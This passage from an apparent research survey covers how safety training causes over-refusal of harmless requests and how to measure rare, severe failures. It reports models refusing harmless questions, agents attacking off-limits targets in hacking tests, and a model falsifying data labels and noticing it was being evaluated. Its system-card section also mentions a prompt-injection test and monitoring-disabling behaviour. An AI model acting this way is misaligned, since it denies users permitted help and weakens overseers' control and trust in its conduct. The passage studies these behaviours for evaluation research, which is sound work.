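A single quality score discourages bare refusals to some extent, as in the earlier calculation where training on the worst 25% made them rarer. But a cost model will probably give a refusal one of the lowest costs available, so only the helpfulness reward counts against it. Under a limit on average cost, the refusal's low cost can also offset the high cost of a harmful answer elsewhere. Peng and colleagues warn of this combination, in which a model is overly restrictive on some prompts and unsafe on others.

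Limits applied while a model generates its answer can cause similar problems. When Ji, Ramesh and colleagues added a penalty for harm to ARGS, an existing method that chooses one token at a time, most of its answers became very short and unhelpful, because a short answer is less likely to break the limit.

Recent measurements show that safer models often, but not always, refuse more harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit, argues for measuring over-refusal and harmful compliance together, since a model can improve on one by getting worse on the other. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) shows the same pattern in reasoning models. The existing method R2D refused most harmful requests but often greatly increased refusals of harmless ones. SafeChain, another existing method, reduced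 refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection. The paper's own method did better on both measures together, though it still refused a noticeable share of harmless requests in some settings.

Other results suggest the trade-off isn't fixed. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that its added safety training slightly increased over-refusal in Gemma-2-2B and either didn't change it or slightly reduced it in the other models. DOOR, the refusal-training method described earlier, made prefilling attacks much less successful without increasing refusals of harmless requests.

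Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals causes over-refusal even without tail weighting. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that over-refusal appears early in this training. A model represents similarly worded requests in much the same way, even when one is harmful and the other is harmless, so teaching it to refuse the harmful request also changes its response to the harmless one.

Wrong labels aren't necessary either. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied training in which every harmless look-alike came with a helpful answer. In Llama-2-7B, the two kinds of request were easy to tell apart in a middle layer of the network but increasingly overlapped in later ones. Updates from harmful examples also resembled one another, so they added up. For a harmless look-alike, a small training step on harmful examples changes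 the log-odds of refusing by about

learning rate × (overlap with the update for refusing − overlap with the update for helping)

Chen, Hao and colleagues found that updates on harmful examples point more in the direction of refusing, so each step pulls the model towards turning the parent away.

The formula gives some reason to expect tail weighting to make over-refusal worse. Giving harmful examples ten times the weight makes this pull ten times as strong, unless harmless look-alikes get extra weight too. Chen, Hao and colleagues considered giving harmful examples less weight, but warn that this could weaken refusals the model ought to make. Instead, they remove the directions in the look-alikes' updates that are shared with the harmful examples, and train the model to represent the two groups differently. Their method reduced over-refusal by up to 14.03% more than the next best, in relative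 terms, with slightly better safety. RAD's tests didn't count refusals of harmless questions, so they can't show whether its safer versions refused more of them.

Coarse severity labels could add to the problem. Suppose an overcautious judge marks every answer that contains a dose as unsafe, and training subtracts 2 points from each. If β is 0.2 and the eight answers start out equally likely, the three correct doses together fall to fewer than one answer in 3,000, and bare refusals rise to 12%. If the judge could instead mark the correct doses as a slight risk, with a penalty of 0.1 points, and keep the 2-point penalty for the overdose, the parent would get a correct dose 79% of the time and a refusal less than 3% of the time.

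The closest real evidence is OpenAI's change from refusal training to graded safety scores, but that comparison didn't isolate the effect of the grades.

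## How can an evaluation measure rare and severe failures?

Developers can't tell whether risk-averse training has made overdoses rarer unless they can measure how often the model recommends one. Win rates and average safety scores barely change when rare failures become more or less common. Suppose an update doubles the rate of overdoses from one to two per 10,000 answers. The model's win rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves a win rate from 1,000 comparisons by about 1.6 points. An average safety score on a scale from 0 to 1 falls by no more than 0.0001. Counting overdoses directly works better, but a developer would need about 235,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

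### What a clean test proves

If each answer has an independent probability p of failing, the chance that n answers contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. A clean test rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

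p ≈ −log(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, since a model that passes 1,000 tests may never fail. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n instead of 3/n. If the test contains one failure, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

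The rule also assumes that the tests are independent samples of how people use the model. A thousand answers to one wording of the toddler question can only put an upper limit on the failure rate for that wording. If most failures come from a few prompts, ten answers to each of 100 prompts give less information than one answer to each of 1,000 different prompts.

### Forecasting from near misses

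A pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish a query that almost never fails from one that fails fairly often but happened to pass. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses differences in how often queries fail to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two wordings of the parent's question might have elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a billion, and both would pass an ordinary test.

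Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, define three measures of risk for a deployment with n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

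The measures can disagree, as this invented example with 10,000 queries shows.

| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency (threshold 1%) | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten queries at 2%, the rest at one in a million | 2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| Every query at one in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0% | 63% |

In the top row, a developer could fix most of the problem by finding ten bad queries. In the bottom row, no query stands out, but a failure is more likely than not.

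To forecast these measures, the researchers convert each elicitation probability into a score that rises with it:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries scoring above ψ:

log S(ψ) = a · ψ + b

The worst of n queries should have roughly the score that only 1/n of all queries exceed. Setting S to 1/n gives this score as −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

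The line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three families of distributions, whatever the ordinary values look like. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the line is nearly straight far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel tail here, but a test may be too small to reach the straight part.

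Suppose a developer tests 1,000 wordings of the parent's question. The tenth-riskiest has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an overdose, and the riskiest has a chance of one in 10,000. Extending a line through those two points gives the riskiest wording a chance of one in 460 among 10,000 wordings, one in 60 among 100,000 and one in 15 among a million. Yet sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 tested wordings would almost certainly have produced no overdose.

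### How good the forecasts were

The main experiments covered requests for dangerous chemical and biological information about 19 substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each. The researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the straight line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a curve to all the test queries instead of just the top ten. In the table, a log error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The two lower rows are for forecasts from 1,000 queries.

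| Measure | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average log error | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line was clearly better, and it erred less often on the dangerous side. Its worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But their average log error was 1.7, a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of those errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

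Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers. This understates the risk because a model can reveal the same information in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a revealing keyword. The average log error for worst-query risk was only 0.17, but the test required at least a million answers.

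Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and forecast how likely the worst of them were to make the model choose a misaligned action in a multiple-choice question. The average absolute error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. This is evidence that the method works for ordinary uses as well as attempts at misuse, though multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it acts freely.

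The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Attackers break this assumption when they change their approach after a refusal. Ordinary users can break it too. If a manufacturer starts selling a children's painkiller at a new strength, questions from before the change will be a poor basis for forecasting overdoses after it.

The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most 5,000, while forecasting for a service with a billion queries a day from a test of 1,000 would require a factor of a million. The researchers think the line could extend that far, but it depends on ten points, and they acknowledge that a different set of test queries can change the forecast. Such a forecast is better suited to warning a developer about a problem than to showing that there isn't one.

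### Making failures common enough to count

Another approach is importance sampling, an old engineering method that makes the model fail more often during the test and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Wu and Hilton tried it on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated the chance that random text of a given kind would make a particular rare token the model's most likely next token. On two small models, the importance sampling methods had average errors of 2.2 to 3.3, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for a method that used the model's internal activations, and 6.5 and 6.9 for guessing the same probability every time. No method was best for every kind of text.

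That result was mildly discouraging for ARC's plan to estimate the probability of catastrophes from a model's internal structure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses internal activations again, this time with an adaptive search. It still estimates the probability of single tokens, but whether an answer recommends an overdose usually depends on the whole answer.

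*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to complete answers. The researchers compare a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more common. They draw k answers from this unsafe version and estimate the original model's failure rate as

(1/k) · Σ h(y) · p_original(y) / p_unsafe(y)

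where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the original model recommends an overdose once in 10,000 answers and the unsafe version does so in 20%. Each overdose then counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005 of a failure. Among 500 answers, about 100 would recommend an overdose, which gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. Direct sampling of 500 answers would find no overdose 95% of the time.

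The method matched direct sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It needs access to the model's weights, and it depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. If steering makes the model recommend poisons but hardly ever misplace a decimal point, a small sample could miss the decimal errors and give a failure rate that is much too low.

The same researchers had another model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the probability rose from 0.02% to 45%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting how the model will respond to the next user who asks for the same thing.

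The researchers also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This test was easier than Jones and colleagues' test, because the unseen group was little more than twice the size of the group used to make the predictions, and a random split would have put rewordings of the same request in both.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach rare failures in stages, and need only a model's answers. Their method, RareTrap, scores each answer for severity, keeps the prompts with the worst scores, and creates variations that are at least as bad. It then repeats the process. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. If 20 of the 100 prompts then in the set pass the target severity, the estimate is

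0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 20/100 = 0.0002

Eshra and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They measured extremely long answers and endless repetition, which waste computing time but rarely hurt anyone. The prompts came from random points in another model's token representations, so they don't necessarily resemble anything a person would type. The researchers therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

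The staged search suits failures that get worse gradually, such as an answer that is twice the normal length, then five times, then fifty. But a misplaced decimal point turns a correct dose into a tenfold overdose in one step, so there may be no slightly excessive doses for the search to build on.

Provoking failures can itself be dangerous when the model is an agent with access to real systems. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) raises this objection to importance sampling and related methods. It proposes forecasting failures from scores that measure how close the model came to failing on each task, and fine-tuning the model to make those forecasts more accurate.

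### How often and how bad

A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares several rules for judging whether an attack has made a model misbehave. One rule counts any response that doesn't contain one of 37 refusal phrases as a failure. It would count the useless reply, the overdose and the correct dose to the parent's question as failures. Another tool looks for toxic language, but dangerous instructions are usually polite. It flagged only 3 of 1,040 responses to an automated attack, and none of those 3 was among the 48 that gave harmful help.

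Graded scores don't solve the problem if the evaluator turns them into a yes or no. One judge in the comparison scores harm from 1 to 5 and counts 3 or more as a failure, while the strictest convention counts only a 5. If 1,000 answers included thirty 3s, eight 4s and two 5s, the failure rate would be 4% under the first rule and 0.2% under the second. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests how models respond in mental health counselling, gives each conversation a clinical severity from 1 to 5 and counts 2 or more as a failure. Its attack success rate is therefore the same for a model that is often slightly insensitive and one that equally often puts a patient in danger.

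*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) gives an example of a serious failure that a yes-or-no measure missed. The paper grades AI agents by their most harmful action, on a scale that starts at level 0 for no consequential action. With a filter on the agent's tools, the ordinary attack success rate fell to zero, but in one episode, 2% of the total, the agent still did level 4 harm through a channel the filter didn't cover. That implies about 50 episodes, so even if none had contained a failure, the true failure rate could still have been 6%.

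Frequency and severity can also rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose that in a million answers, model A makes 1,000 minor errors and recommends one overdose, while model B makes 100 minor errors and recommends ten overdoses. Model B has about a ninth of A's failure rate but recommends ten times as many overdoses. Average severity can mislead too, because a model can lower the average severity of its failures just by making more minor errors.

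The simplest measure that preserves both is the share of answers at or above each level of harm:

P(severity ≥ t), for every level t

RareTrap estimates points on this curve, and the dominance test in RAD compares two such curves. CVaR combines frequency and severity into one number, so a reader can't tell whether a bad score came from many moderate harms or a few terrible ones. A worst-of-N win rate is more sensitive to rare bad responses than an ordinary win rate, but it still counts wins rather than measuring severity.

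### What system cards report

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains averages, worst cases, counts and severity grades, but rarely for the same test.

Many of OpenAI's results are average rates of safe responses on difficult conversations. OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. These rates can show that one model is better than another, but they can't be used to estimate how many people a model will harm.

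The tests of deliberate attacks come closer to a worst case. In one, a model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. In another, the security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the model would read. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are averages over many scenarios, so 8.5% could mean that each attack had about a 0.6% chance of success in every scenario, or that attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest. Publishing the success rate for each scenario would show which is closer to the truth.

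OpenAI came closest to measuring rare and severe failures when it simulated its employees' coding work. It took 54,218 past tasks and had each model write a new final turn, while another model imitated the software tools' responses. A monitor then graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

| Severity of flagged behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
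| 3 or higher | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| 4 | 0 flags | 0 flags |

Reporting the counts is good practice because readers can use them to work out the uncertainty. The newer model had 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above. If the flags were independent, the true reduction was probably between 30% and 69%. Although there were no level 4 flags, their true rate could still be as high as about 55 in a million tasks, by the rule of three.

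The severity scale is less informative. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers behaviour that seemed to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The difference between the two levels therefore depends more on apparent intent than on damage, and an agent that carelessly deleted a hospital's only patient records could get the same grade as one that deleted a few test files.

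OpenAI also reports zero failures on several tests. In one, it planted off-limits targets around very difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that passing such a narrow test doesn't show the model would respect limits elsewhere.

Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, support that caution. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI's planted targets tested much the same kind of restraint, but the model's clean record on them did not extend to AISI's exercises.

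Some evaluations report zero failures without giving the number of runs. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's rate of destructive actions in simulated office work as 0.0%, which could mean none in 200 runs or none in 20,000. The upper limit on the true rate would be 1.5% in the first case and 0.015% in the second.

Even large samples are weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on AI welfare. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm this would do. The rule of three puts the rate with that explanation below 0.015%, but this bound accounts only for uncertainty due to chance. At one level of reasoning effort, 41.1% of the model's samples in Apollo's tests included a remark about being evaluated.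 Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 rates the overall risk of misalignment as "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees but describes such assessments as largely a matter of "vibes". In one test, Anthropic measured how much the model helped expert teams with biological research plans. It identified the highest-rated plan and noted that no plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Reporting the maximum makes sense when a single success could cause severe harm. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should have made clear what higher score would have triggered its next safety threshold.

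### A report on the tail

A useful report on answers to questions about children's medicines would begin with the source of the prompts and the number of answers the developer drew for each. In a hypothetical example, the developer randomly samples 100,000 questions from the previous month and draws one answer to each.

| Worst likely result of following the answer | Answers | Rate per million | 95% range per million |
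|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | 240 | 2,400 | 2,110 to 2,720 |
| A visit to hospital | 12 | 120 | 62 to 210 |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0 to 30 |

The ranges don't account for the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would produce about ten false alarms in this sample, almost as many as the twelve hospital cases. People can remove false alarms by checking every flagged answer. Missed failures are harder to correct, because people would have to reread the rest of the 100,000 answers to find them. The developer could insert answers with known overdoses to see how many the judge catches. If it catches 80%, the upper limit for deaths rises from 30 per million to about 38.

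The developer should also report every test it ran. A model that gives a lethal answer once in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing a test of 1,000 answers. If the developer can run the test three times and publish only the best result, that chance rises to 75%.

A random sample would miss most of the riskiest wordings, so a second part of the report could cover prompts that came close to failing and sample many answers to each. That part could also include estimates from importance sampling and extreme-value forecasts, as long as the developer kept them separate from the counts and tested the forecasting method on failures common enough to check.

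The developer also needs to decide in advance what result would stop a release. If the limit is ten potentially fatal answers per million, a count of zero in the table isn't enough, because the true rate could still be three times the limit. To show that the rate is within the limit, the developer would need 300,000 answers with none flagged as potentially fatal if the judge is perfect, or about 375,000 if the judge catches 80% of such answers.
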